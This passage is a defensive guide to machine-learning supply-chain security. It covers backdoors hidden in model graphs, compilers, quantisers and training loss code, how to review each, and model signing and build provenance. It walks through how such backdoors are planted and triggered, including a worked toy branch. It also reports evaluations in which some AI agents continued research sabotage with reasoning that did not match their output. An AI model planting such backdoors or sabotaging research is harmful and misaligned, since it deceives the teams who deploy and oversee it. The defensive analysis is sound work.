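Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They added a connection from the input image to a late layer of an image classifier. A small checkerboard in the corner of the image sent a very large value through this connection and swamped the normal signal. On a standard ten-class image set, the model's accuracy fell from 80.2% without the checkerboard to 10.0% with it, which is no better than guessing.

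The researchers then discarded all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise celebrities. This removed two weight backdoors that they tested for comparison, but the architectural backdoor survived. In their examples, the retrained model identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

Training changes weights to reduce errors on the training examples, but the added branch has no weights. The trigger doesn't occur in those examples, so the branch always contributes zero and causes no errors for training to correct. If the branch did activate by accident during training, the other weights could learn to cancel its output. The attacker therefore needs a rare trigger and a route from the input that avoids learned weights, and a reviewer can look for such a route.

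Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (*ShadowLogic*, 2025) added a similar backdoor to two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, in ONNX format. When the prompt contained a secret phrase, the added operations shifted the model's internal signals away from refusing. On a set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Answers took only 1.2% longer. The researchers expect the backdoor to survive fine-tuning but did not test this.

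Reading the model's code is a poor way to find such a branch. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each file. Nobody raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes, and most people preferred the backdoored version of both models. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor, described roughly how it would work and gave them five more minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors. The sample was small and the time was short, but the participants were given the right files, which a real reviewer would not be.

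### From a model file to a list of differences

Software can compare every operation with the published design, which people do badly. The procedure has four steps.

1. Get the graph. An ONNX file already contains it. For a model with bundled Python code, the reviewer exports the graph in an isolated environment, because exporting runs the code.
2. Build a reference. The reviewer takes the official implementation of the architecture from a trusted library, gives it the same dimensions and exports it with the same version of the same exporter. Random weights will do, since the comparison concerns structure.
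3. Normalise both graphs. This means fixing the input sizes, giving matching names to matching tensors, removing operators that do nothing, and splitting combined operators into basic ones.
4. Match the operators and list whatever is left over. The reviewer looks first at conditionals, custom operators, unexplained constants, and new routes from the input towards the output.

### A graph with one unexplained branch

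Suppose the insurer downloads a small model that sorts claim letters into "pay", "refer to a person" and "reject". The published design has six operators, but the downloaded graph has eleven.

| Node | Operation | Reads from | In the published design? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Look up a vector for each token | The letter's tokens | Yes |
| 2 | Average the vectors | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Multiply by weights A | 2 | Yes, combined with node 4 |
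| 4 | Add bias A | 3 | Yes, combined with node 3 |
| 5 | Replace negative values with zero | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Multiply by weights B, which gives three scores | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | Compare each token with the number 4821 | The letter's tokens | **No** |
| 8 | Take the maximum: 1 if any token matched, otherwise 0 | 7 | **No** |
| 9 | Multiply by the constants (20, 0, 0) | 8 | **No** |
| 10 | Add | 6 and 9 | **No** |
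| 11 | Turn the scores into probabilities | 10 | Yes, but reading from 6 |

Normalising splits the published design's combined operator into nodes 3 and 4, so the download has eleven operators against seven. The four extra ones form a branch. If *z* is the set of scores from node 6 and *g* is the output of node 8, the model now uses

*z*′ = *z* + *g* · (20, 0, 0).

For a letter with scores (1, 2, 4), the model normally gives "reject" a probability of 84%. If the letter contains token 4821, the scores become (21, 2, 4) and the model gives "pay" a probability of almost 100%.

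A search for conditional operators would find nothing, because the graph gets the same effect by multiplying by 0 or 1. Tracing the routes from the input works better. In the published design, only node 1 takes the tokens as input, but in the downloaded graph node 7 does too. If the reviewer deletes every operator that uses learned weights, the downloaded graph still has a path from the tokens to the output, through nodes 7 to 10, while the published design has none.

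Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with such a direct link. That rule catches the toy branch but could miss one that rejoins the network halfway, because the layers after that point have learned weights. Briglia and colleagues' backdoor rejoins this way, adding a fixed vector to the signal in a middle layer, so the reviewer needs the full comparison to find it.

### Differences with innocent causes

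Most differences in a real comparison are harmless. Exporters and optimisers often combine several operators into one to save time (operator fusion). A newer exporter may write the same layer with different operators, and a quantised model has extra operators that convert between number types. Even a node like node 7 can be harmless, because many language models compare tokens with a special padding token to find the positions to ignore. In those models, however, the result goes to the attention layers, not straight to the final scores.

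Using the same exporter for both graphs removes much of this noise. Optimising both graphs may remove more, but the optimiser can introduce errors. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of the ONNX optimiser on more than 500 models, in which about 9.2% of optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model, and nearly 30% of the classification models changed in accuracy. The reviewer should therefore keep the original graph and check any suspicious difference against it.

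Schulz and colleagues also recommend hashing the whole graph and keeping public registries of hashes for verified models. A matching hash quickly confirms that the graph is the verified one, but a mismatch does not by itself show tampering, because a legitimate re-export also changes the hash.

If the team has a trusted reference, it can avoid most of this work by loading the downloaded weights into the reference graph and deploying that. This leaves out any branch added to the downloaded graph. The loader should report any tensor that has no counterpart in the reference graph, and the reviewer should investigate it, because Briglia and colleagues stored their added vector among the weights. This method does not detect or remove a backdoor in the learned weights themselves.

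### When there is no trusted reference

A new architecture may exist only in its publisher's own code. A language model mostly repeats one block many times, so the reviewer can then compare the blocks with each other and look for any with extra operators. This would not expose ShadowLogic, which makes the same change in every block. The reviewer can also calculate the range of values that each operator can produce. An operator whose output is always 0 or 1, like node 8, needs an explanation.

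Findings from scanners that look for suspicious patterns without a reference design are hard to interpret. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes how Protect AI's scanner Guardian flagged a popular ONNX model called SoccerTwos for an architectural backdoor. No public analysis had shown that the suspicious part could be triggered, so the paper treats such findings as suspicions. It also warns that an attacker can spread a trigger's logic over several layers so that no single part looks wrong.

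Backdoors can also be detected by monitoring the model while it runs. Briglia and colleagues measured how similar the signal was from each layer to the next and trained a detector on clean inputs only. On one model, it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of the clean ones. On the other, it flagged 92.4% of triggered prompts and 9.9% of clean ones. It could also usually identify the trigger word. But it can only detect a backdoor once somebody uses the trigger, and at 10,000 clean prompts a day, even a 2.6% error rate means about 260 false alarms. An attacker who knows about the detector could also make smaller changes across several layers to try to evade it.

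### Leaks between users in the same batch

Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, but each user's answer should depend only on their own request. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor can break this separation. An attacker who sends the trigger can receive another user's answer, replace it, or steer it. In one steering test, the backdoor made three language models repeat the other user's question, with success rates of 93% to 100% at the best layer for each model.

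Copying and replacing answers took only 19 extra operators in a graph of more than 4,000, and added only 8 KB to a 5.7 GB model. The attacker can eavesdrop on whoever shares the batch but can't choose who that is, so it is hard to target a particular person.

To find such leaks, the researchers built the Batch Isolation Checker, which applies data-flow analysis to an ONNX graph. Instead of just marking data as tainted, it gives each user a number and follows every user's data separately. For each value in the graph, it records a pair (*a*, *b*), the lowest and highest numbers among the users who could have influenced that value. User 2's input starts as (2, 2). When an operator combines two values, the result gets

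(*a*₁, *b*₁) ⋆ (*a*₂, *b*₂) = (min(*a*₁, *a*₂), max(*b*₁, *b*₂)).

Adding a value from user 1 to one from user 3 therefore gives (1, 3). The two numbers differ, which shows that the value mixes data from different users. Later operators can only lower the first number or raise the second, so the numbers will still differ. The model's weights belong to no user and start as (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other pair unchanged when the two are combined. When an operator only moves data around, the checker moves the pairs in the same way. At the end, every part of user 2's output must have the pair (2, 2).

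Passing the check proves that no user's output depends on another user's input, whatever anyone types, so the reviewer doesn't need to know the trigger. Such a proof is possible because a computation graph has much simpler control flow than an ordinary program. The proof holds only for the input sizes checked, so the team has to repeat the check for every size it uses. It also assumes that the server forms batches correctly and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and it doesn't cover timing leaks. The toy model would pass, because its branch affects only the letter that contains the trigger.

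Küchler and colleagues tried the checker on 1,680 public model files. It proved 361 safe, found leaks in 269 and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The checker could reach a result only if a file was valid, used batching, had fixed tensor sizes and contained only operators that the checker has rules for. No analysis took more than 30 minutes.

The 269 leaks were accidental and all came from an operator that converts numbers to 8 bits while the model runs and sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the entire batch. If one user's values run from 0 to 1, they are rounded in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If another user's request contains a 10, the steps grow to about 0.04 for both users, and the first user's result can change slightly. This would be hard to exploit, but it breaks the rule that requests should not affect each other.

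### A compiler that adds the backdoor

A compromised compiler can defeat this comparison by adding a branch after the reviewer has approved the graph. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified the compiler TVM to insert a trigger detector into every model it compiled. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on accuracy on clean inputs.

Testing the compiled model is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The trigger for text was a particular pattern of gaps between repeated words, one of about 4.8 million possible patterns, and it did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. For images, there were 2^300 possible triggers.

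The researchers also examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. The names of three extra functions gave clues to their purpose, but an attacker who distributes compiled models could remove the names. Clifford and colleagues consider detection at this stage generally intractable, though possible for someone who knows exactly what to look for. They advise against using precompiled models or unverifiable proprietary compilers where safety is critical. The insurer can avoid precompiled models by compiling its own.

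### An honest compiler that activates one

Compiling the model in-house doesn't help if the attack works with an unmodified compiler. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, exploited the rounding differences that compilers introduce when they rearrange arithmetic. Their example of operator fusion is

((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0  →  0.1*x* + 0.2.

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each step. The version on the right has fewer steps, so the last digits can differ. In the models the researchers first tested, compilation changed the outputs by less than a millionth and never changed the predicted class in their sample.

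An attacker can use this tiny difference to activate a backdoor. The attacker trains the model so that a triggered input produces a value just below a threshold before compilation and just above it afterwards. Later layers then turn that change into a different answer. In tests on six image models with three compilers and two types of hardware, the trigger had no effect before compilation. After compilation, it succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases, and predictions for clean inputs stayed the same at least 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors scored the uncompiled models similarly to clean ones.

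Comparing graphs can't find this backdoor, because the source graph matches the published design and the compiler's changes are legitimate. Testing with a different compiler may not find it either. In one experiment, an attack aimed at PyTorch's compiler on a GPU succeeded 99.8% of the time. It succeeded only about 10.8% of the time, close to guessing, with the same compiler on a CPU and with the other two compilers. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate on three models from almost 100% to between 5% and 24%, which was still above the rate for clean models.

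Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most-downloaded image models they could find on Hugging Face and reported "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. They searched for images on which a model scored two classes almost equally, so that a rounding difference could change its answer. The resulting triggers covered a large part of the image. These triggers show that a compiled model can give a different answer from its source when the top two answers are nearly tied.

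### A quantiser that activates one

Quantisation changes a model much more than compilation does, which gives an attacker more to exploit. If a quantiser rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can first train a malicious model and then retrain it to behave well, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. Quantising the published model then restores the malicious behaviour. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), a model attacked this way produced secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after quantisation to 8 bits.

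That method needed exact rounding ranges, which are impractical to calculate for the most popular GGUF types because their quantiser adjusts its scale to fit whole groups of weights. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the ranges from the difference between each weight and its quantised value. They tested three models and nine GGUF types, and one published model could target all nine types at once. The gap between the quantised and full-precision models was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting the attacker's content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

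The attack can work even if everyone who handles the model after the attacker is honest. A volunteer often makes the GGUF file from the original weights with a clean copy of the quantiser, and the graph and file hashes can all be correct. A review of the full-precision model would still miss the attack.

This kind of backdoor is much easier to catch than one that needs a secret phrase, because quantisation itself is the trigger. Given twenty coding tasks, the full-precision model in the 2024 experiment would produce about 17 secure answers, and the quantised version probably none or one. The team only has to test the right file for the right behaviour. The insurer's assistant doesn't write code, so the reviewer should put several hundred typical customer questions to both versions, on the server build that will go into service, and read the pairs of answers that differ in substance.

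## Reviewing training code for tampering

A compiler or quantiser works on an already trained model. Training code has much more influence because it determines the model's weights and the final score the team sees. The insurer can't check how the publisher trained the downloaded model, but it has every line of its own fine-tuning script. Malware scanners won't help much with that script, because a harmful line may only do arithmetic, like the lines around it.

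### Where a small change is enough

Training repeats a short loop. The program loads a batch of examples with their labels (the correct answers), runs the model on the examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. At the end, the team picks one checkpoint and tests it on examples the model has not seen.

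| Part of the code | What a small change can do | What can still look normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data loading | Leave out one group of examples, or repeat another far too often | The stored dataset and its hash |
| Labels | Swap the answers for one kind of example | The text of every example |
| Loss | Train the model on a second, hidden task | The stored data, and accuracy on ordinary examples |
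| Checkpoint selection | Keep a bad checkpoint, or pick the one that did best on the final test | The training itself |
| Evaluation | Skip hard examples, or count some wrong answers as right | The model, which is no better or worse than before |

Choosing a checkpoint by its final test score, whether deliberately or by accident, can make a model look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints are all 90% accurate and the test has 400 letters, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations too high on average, so the team will report about 92.8%. Checkpoints from the same run tend to make the same mistakes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. The team can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint on one set of examples and testing it once on another.

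### A backdoor planted through the loss

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's weights by changing only the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

The altered code makes copies of some training examples in memory, adds the trigger to them and gives them the label that the attacker wants. It then measures the model's error on these copies and mixes it into the loss:

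*L* = *α*₀ *L*(main task) + *α*₁ *L*(backdoor task).

The code sets the two coefficients during the run because the attacker can't tune them in advance. The unmodified optimiser lowers the combined loss, so the model learns both tasks. The dataset files on disk never change, so comparing the dataset's hash with the published one doesn't reveal the tampering.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photos, a model trained from scratch was 65.3% accurate with or without the backdoor. The backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 99% of images that contained the trigger. Another test used a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, and the trigger was a director's name, which people might write in a review anyway. The model's accuracy stayed at about 91%, but it rated 98% of reviews that mentioned the director as positive, up from 53%.

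The automated tests in three of the most popular PyTorch repositories would have missed this because they checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes code poisoning as the type of backdoor attack with the widest range of victims, because it tampers with code that many people share.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a way to detect the attack. During training, PyTorch records the operations behind each loss value in a computation graph, which it uses to work out how to adjust the weights. The graph covers both the model and the loss. The altered code has to run the model an extra time to measure the backdoor error, and the extra run appears in the graph. An expert can therefore build the graph from clean code, check it and sign it. A program then compares it with the graph behind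 every loss value, because the attack can succeed even if it is active in only a few training steps.

The method assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and can't alter the signed graph, but an insider may be able to do much more. The graph records operations but not training examples, so swapping labels in the data loader leaves it unchanged. Code that changed the weights without changing the graph would also go undetected, although the researchers knew of no efficient way to do this. They built a prototype but gave no false positive rate. Models whose graph legitimately varies from step to step would probably cause many false alarms.

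The extra work also takes time and memory, but the team can use this as a clue only if it knows how much a clean run needs on the same hardware with the same settings.

### The review, step by step

The reviewer should begin with the code that actually ran, which may differ from the current main branch. They should then work backwards from the weight updates, the choice of checkpoint and the reported score, keeping all the code that can influence any of them. Data-flow analysis can automate much of this tracing, and a tool that compares the parsed structure of two versions can filter out changes to layout and comments. The reviewer should also include settings files and installed packages, because they can change the result even when the script stays the same.

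Next, the reviewer lists every term in the loss, with its coefficient and the reason for it. The insurer's classifier for claim letters should have only one term, cross-entropy. For each letter, this is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If *p* is 0.8 for one letter and 0.5 for another, the average loss is (0.223 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.458. The reviewer can test the code with a dummy model that always returns these two probabilities. If the code returns 0.52, it is adding something to the cross-entropy.

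This test won't catch a term that becomes active only late in training, so the reviewer also has to look for conditions that depend on the step number or the loss. Loss code that runs the model twice, creates new inputs or labels, or calculates its own gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) also needs an explanation. Some legitimate training methods do these things, but the description of the experiment should then include them.

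To check the data, the reviewer counts the examples and labels before and after each transformation, accounts for every missing example, and compares a few dozen transformed examples with the originals.

The reviewer then compares the configuration with the run log. If the configuration specifies 10,000 letters, batches of 20 and three passes through the data, the log should show 3 × 10,000 / 20 = 1,500 steps. A match is fairly weak evidence because the training code writes the log, so someone who altered the code could also have altered the log. The job scheduler is a separate system, so its record of the running time is a useful second check.

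Finally, the reviewer reruns a small training job from the reviewed source. A few hundred letters and 50 steps are enough. The job runs in a fresh container with verified packages, a fixed random seed and PyTorch's setting for deterministic algorithms. The reviewer runs it twice to confirm that it repeats exactly, then runs the same job on the machine that did the real training and compares the loss at every step with the container run. If the losses match up to step 17 and differ at step 18, the reviewer examines what happens at step 18.

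GPU results can also vary without tampering, because the order of additions affects rounding. Running a small job on a CPU instead removes most of this variation. But the rerun tests only whether the training machine follows the reviewed source. It will repeat any mistake in that source, and a short job misses anything that happens only late in training or across many machines. Linking the final weights to the source requires a signed attestation of the full run.

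### A bug or sabotage?

Suppose somebody makes this change to the insurer's data loader, with the commit message "Simplify filter":

```diff
 def load_letters(path):
     letters = read_file(path)
-    return [x for x in letters if x.label is not None]
+    return [x for x in letters if x.label]
```

The old line removed letters that nobody had labelled. The new one looks like a shorter way to do the same thing, but it also removes every letter labelled "pay". This happens because the labels are numbers, with 0 for "pay", 1 for "refer to a person" and 2 for "reject", and Python treats 0 as false.

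If 6,000 of the 10,000 training letters are labeled "pay", the loading function drops them and leaves 4,000. The model is never trained on a claim that deserves payment, so it learns to refer or reject every claim. The test doesn't reveal the problem because the same function loads the test letters and drops 600 of the 1,000. If the model gets 372 of the remaining 400 right, the team reports an accuracy of 93%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 letters would be 37.2%.

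Counting the labels or checking the log exposes the fault immediately, since the log shows 600 steps instead of 1,500. Rerunning the job from this source doesn't help, because the source contains the error.

The line itself can't show whether its author meant harm, since honest Python programmers make this mistake too. The reviewer has to look at the circumstances:

- Did the same person also remove a check on the number of letters?
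- Does the author use the same shorthand elsewhere, where it does no damage?
- Did the author see that 60% of the data had gone and carry on?
- If a coding agent wrote the line, what had it been reading?
- Did the change go through the usual approval?

One odd answer means little, but several justify a security investigation. In either case, the repair is to restore the line, retrain and test again. The reviewer should first save the logs, the commit history and an image of the training machine, because retraining could overwrite the evidence.

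A strange result can also come from a bug in the framework. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes 31 silent bugs in PyTorch 2.6.0 and 2.7.0, including four that gave wrong outputs and one that gave a wrong gradient. The reviewer should try another version of PyTorch before accusing a colleague of tampering.

### What a program can check and what needs a person

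A program can check that every label is valid, that no letter is in both the training and test sets, that the loss has the expected value, and that the log matches the configuration. None of these checks requires knowledge of the insurance business.

The code alone doesn't show whether the team meant to drop letters under 50 words, or whether a second loss term belongs in the experiment. It also doesn't show that accuracy is a poor measure for an insurer that worries most about wrongly rejected claims. Somebody has to know these things, and preferably write them down before training starts.

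Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, measured how much a written description helps. They collected 92 real mismatches between research papers and their code, mostly in AI, and had GPT-5 insert another 543 into the code of 204 papers. The mismatches affected data processing, losses, training and evaluation, among other parts. They then asked 22 language models to find the mismatches. Without the paper, the leading models' detection rate on the real mismatches fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points, or nearly half.

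### How many flaws reviewers find

In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the real mismatches from SciCoQA. In their system, also called Dude, some agents start from the paper and look for matching code, while others start from the code and look for a matching description. The agents then check each other's findings and discard trivial ones.

| Reviewer | Mismatches | Share found | Share of reports that were correct |
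| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 real | 46.7% | – |
| GPT-5 | 543 inserted by GPT-5 itself | 70.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 92 real | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several GPT-5.4 agents without Dude's extra checks | 92 real | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude with GPT-5.4 | 92 real | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Dude used only 7% more tokens than GPT-5.4 alone, so most of the improvement came from better organisation. Today's models are stronger and would probably find more.

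The single models had the most trouble with code that does something the paper never mentions. A hidden loss term is an example, so the overall rates may overstate how well these models detect tampering. Dude's average improvement was also largest for this type of mismatch, at 28.5 percentage points across four models.

The better models raised few false alarms. On 20 papers that Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined closely, GPT-5 reported 66 genuine mismatches and nine false ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 53 genuine and three false. The smaller open model GPT-OSS 20B reported 72 genuine and 31 false. A warning from one of the better models therefore deserves attention, but a clean report from a single model is weak evidence that the code is sound.

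These figures are only a rough guide to how often a review would catch sabotage. Nobody was trying to hide the mismatches, and the dataset excludes ordinary bugs like the one in the insurer's loader. A saboteur who expects a review would probably escape detection more often than these rates suggest.

There is less evidence on human reviewers, and it comes from a different task. Practitioners mostly missed the backdoors in Briglia and colleagues' model code, which suggests that a quick look by a colleague is a weak safeguard. They had very little time, so the result doesn't show that models are better reviewers than people.

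### When the attacker works there

An insider who can log in to the training machine may not need to get a harmful line past a reviewer. In one disputed example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and said that November that he had attacked a research team's training jobs in June and July by writing and altering code. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) also gives the former intern's account. He admits using a program written by GPT to stop or freeze one colleague's jobs about five times in ten days, because he thought the colleague was taking other people's computing time, but he denies poisoning any models.

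Former colleagues allege much more, including interference with two projects between March and July 2024. According to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which relies mainly on their report, an engineer eventually found an altered file in the installed copy of PyTorch on one training machine. The former intern had not publicly answered these detailed allegations by mid-October 2026. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. An appeal is pending.

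Reading the project's own code would not reveal a change to an installed library, so the reviewer should compare the installed files on every training machine with the official package. If a job fails on one machine but works in a fresh container, the reviewer should check that machine first.

Other insiders do damage without touching the training code. A Beijing engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for deleting a company's AI data, according to Sina's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026). Code review doesn't help against this, but backups and limited permissions do.

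A coding agent with access to the training system is also an insider. The UK's AI Security Institute found no case in which the Claude models it tested began to sabotage research unprompted. When the institute started the models partway through work that already undermined the research, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its reasoning didn't match its output, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on an agent's explanation of its own change. *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs designed to encourage sabotage, in many cases because they were too eager to play a role or finish the task.

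### Does AI-written code make review weaker or stronger?

Coding agents can write code faster than people can read it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use them. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the agents' code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The answers support the worry that more code is being read less carefully, though they are self-reported and the sample wasn't representative.

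The opposing argument is that an AI reviewer can read every change cheaply and never gets tired. Dude's results show that AI review can work quite well when there is a description to compare the code with. But only 12% of surveyed developers relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code, which means many teams are getting more code without this additional review.

Even a thorough code review can miss tampering, because an agent that can run commands could alter a dataset or an installed library without leaving any sign in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

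AI probably makes review stronger for a team that writes down what each experiment should do, has a model check every change against that description, and controls what its agents can touch, but weaker for a team that does none of this. The insurer's script is a few hundred lines, so a person can read all of it. A second model, preferably from a different developer than the one that wrote the code, can then check it against the team's description. The insurer should also give its coding agents no write access to the training machine or the stored data, so that their changes can reach a training run only through a reviewed commit.

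## Verifying signatures, provenance and builds

A reviewed commit protects the insurer only if the model on its servers came from that commit. After the review, somebody still has to train, convert, upload and download the weights, and tampering at any of these steps would remove that protection. A reviewer can use four kinds of evidence to check for tampering.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What can still be wrong |
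| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | Is this the same file? | The file may already have been malicious when someone recorded the hash |
| Signature | Who vouches for it? | The signer may be careless or dishonest, or a thief may have the key |
| Provenance attestation | What produced it? | The source code or the build service may be malicious |
| Reproducible build | Can someone else produce it again? | The source code may be malicious |

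SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A publisher signs a hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A provenance attestation also has a signature, and it links the file's hash to the source repository, build service and settings that produced the file.

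A user who relies on a signature or an attestation has to trust whoever made it. A reproducible build requires less trust because a second party can build the same source on another machine and should get an identical file. To escape notice, an attacker would have to compromise both machines in the same way.

### One signature for a whole model

A large model usually comes as several weight files, called shards, along with its configuration, tokenizer and chat template. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine correctly signed files from different versions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, therefore recommends one signature over the whole collection.

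*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. The signing tool hashes every file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the method works for any model format. To verify the model, the user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

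Suppose someone has tampered with the insurer's copy of a three-shard model. The table shows only the first four characters of each hash.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on disk | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | 5be1 | 5be1 | Match |
| Chat template | 77c0 | 77c0 | Match |
| Shard 1 | a41f | a41f | Match |
| Shard 2 | 09d3 | e852 | **Altered** |
| Shard 3 | c6b7 | None | **Missing** |
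| helper.py | None | 31aa | **Added** |

One mismatch makes the whole model fail verification. The attacker could change shard 2's entry in the manifest to e852, but the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the user has to tell the tool whose signature to expect.

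Hashing each file separately lets the tool work on many files at once. It also lets a user who needs only the safetensors files verify those and skip the pickles in the same folder. The skipped files are unverified, so the user should delete them.

### What a transparency log adds

A signing key that a publisher keeps for years may eventually be stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this with keys that expire shortly after use. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as a company's login system, and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that identity. An automated build can get a certificate the same way.

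Sigstore also records the signature in a public transparency log. People can add entries to the log but can't remove any unnoticed. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. Because each level halves the number of hashes, proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes (2^20 is slightly over a million).

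Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that publishers can monitor the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make. The log doesn't prevent such signatures, and it helps only if somebody compares its entries with the planned releases.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and according to CoSAI, NGC was the first major model hub to do this. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, as its example. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the copy matches Meta's original. In the instructions, the reviewer downloads NVIDIA's certificate from the company's own catalogue service. The reviewer should save this certificate and investigate if a later download gives a different one.

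IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OpenSSF specification, said Google's Kaggle was another hub adopting the specification. When OpenSSF launched version 1.0 of the signing tool in April 2025, neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face showed users whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. A publisher can sign a model without the hub's help by adding the signature file to the repository, but many of the models the insurer considers will probably have no signature.

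### The SLSA build levels

A signature on a finished file doesn't show how the publisher built the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google released in 2021 and later gave to OpenSSF, covers the build process. Its *Build* track defines four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the build ran | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
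| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the malicious packages didn't come from a build service, so a user who required signed provenance could have rejected them.

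SLSA states that L3 doesn't cover a compromise of the build service, for example by one of its employees. L3 also doesn't stop a producer from running a risky build, such as one that sends part of the work to an outside machine. A malicious package with a name one letter away from a popular one can also have flawless provenance.

### How far the levels apply to training

Conversion and quantisation are much like ordinary software builds. They start from fixed files and often finish within hours, so a second party can repeat them and compare the results. Training is harder because, as Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* explained in 2024, training runs are long, expensive and difficult to isolate. At the higher levels, the program that writes the provenance must also be outside the control of the person who starts the run. If the insurer's engineer has full access to the training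 machine and generates the provenance record there, that record reaches L1 at best.

*SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generates provenance for small image classifiers trained on GitHub's build service. It leaves models that need GPUs or many hours of training to future work. Provenance is still useful at the lower SLSA levels. If someone finds a serious flaw in a training framework, for example, a team can look up which of its models used the affected version.

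An attacker could replace a checkpoint while a long training run is interrupted, and the run would resume from the altered weights. Google's signing library can sign every checkpoint to prevent this, but Google left the feature off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them causes delays.

A signed record of training is also hard to confirm by repeating the run. Even if someone has the money to do so, the second run will rarely give identical weights, because different hardware adds numbers in a different order, which affects rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so

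(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

PyTorch's deterministic setting doesn't remove such differences between two kinds of processor.

### Research on verifying a training run

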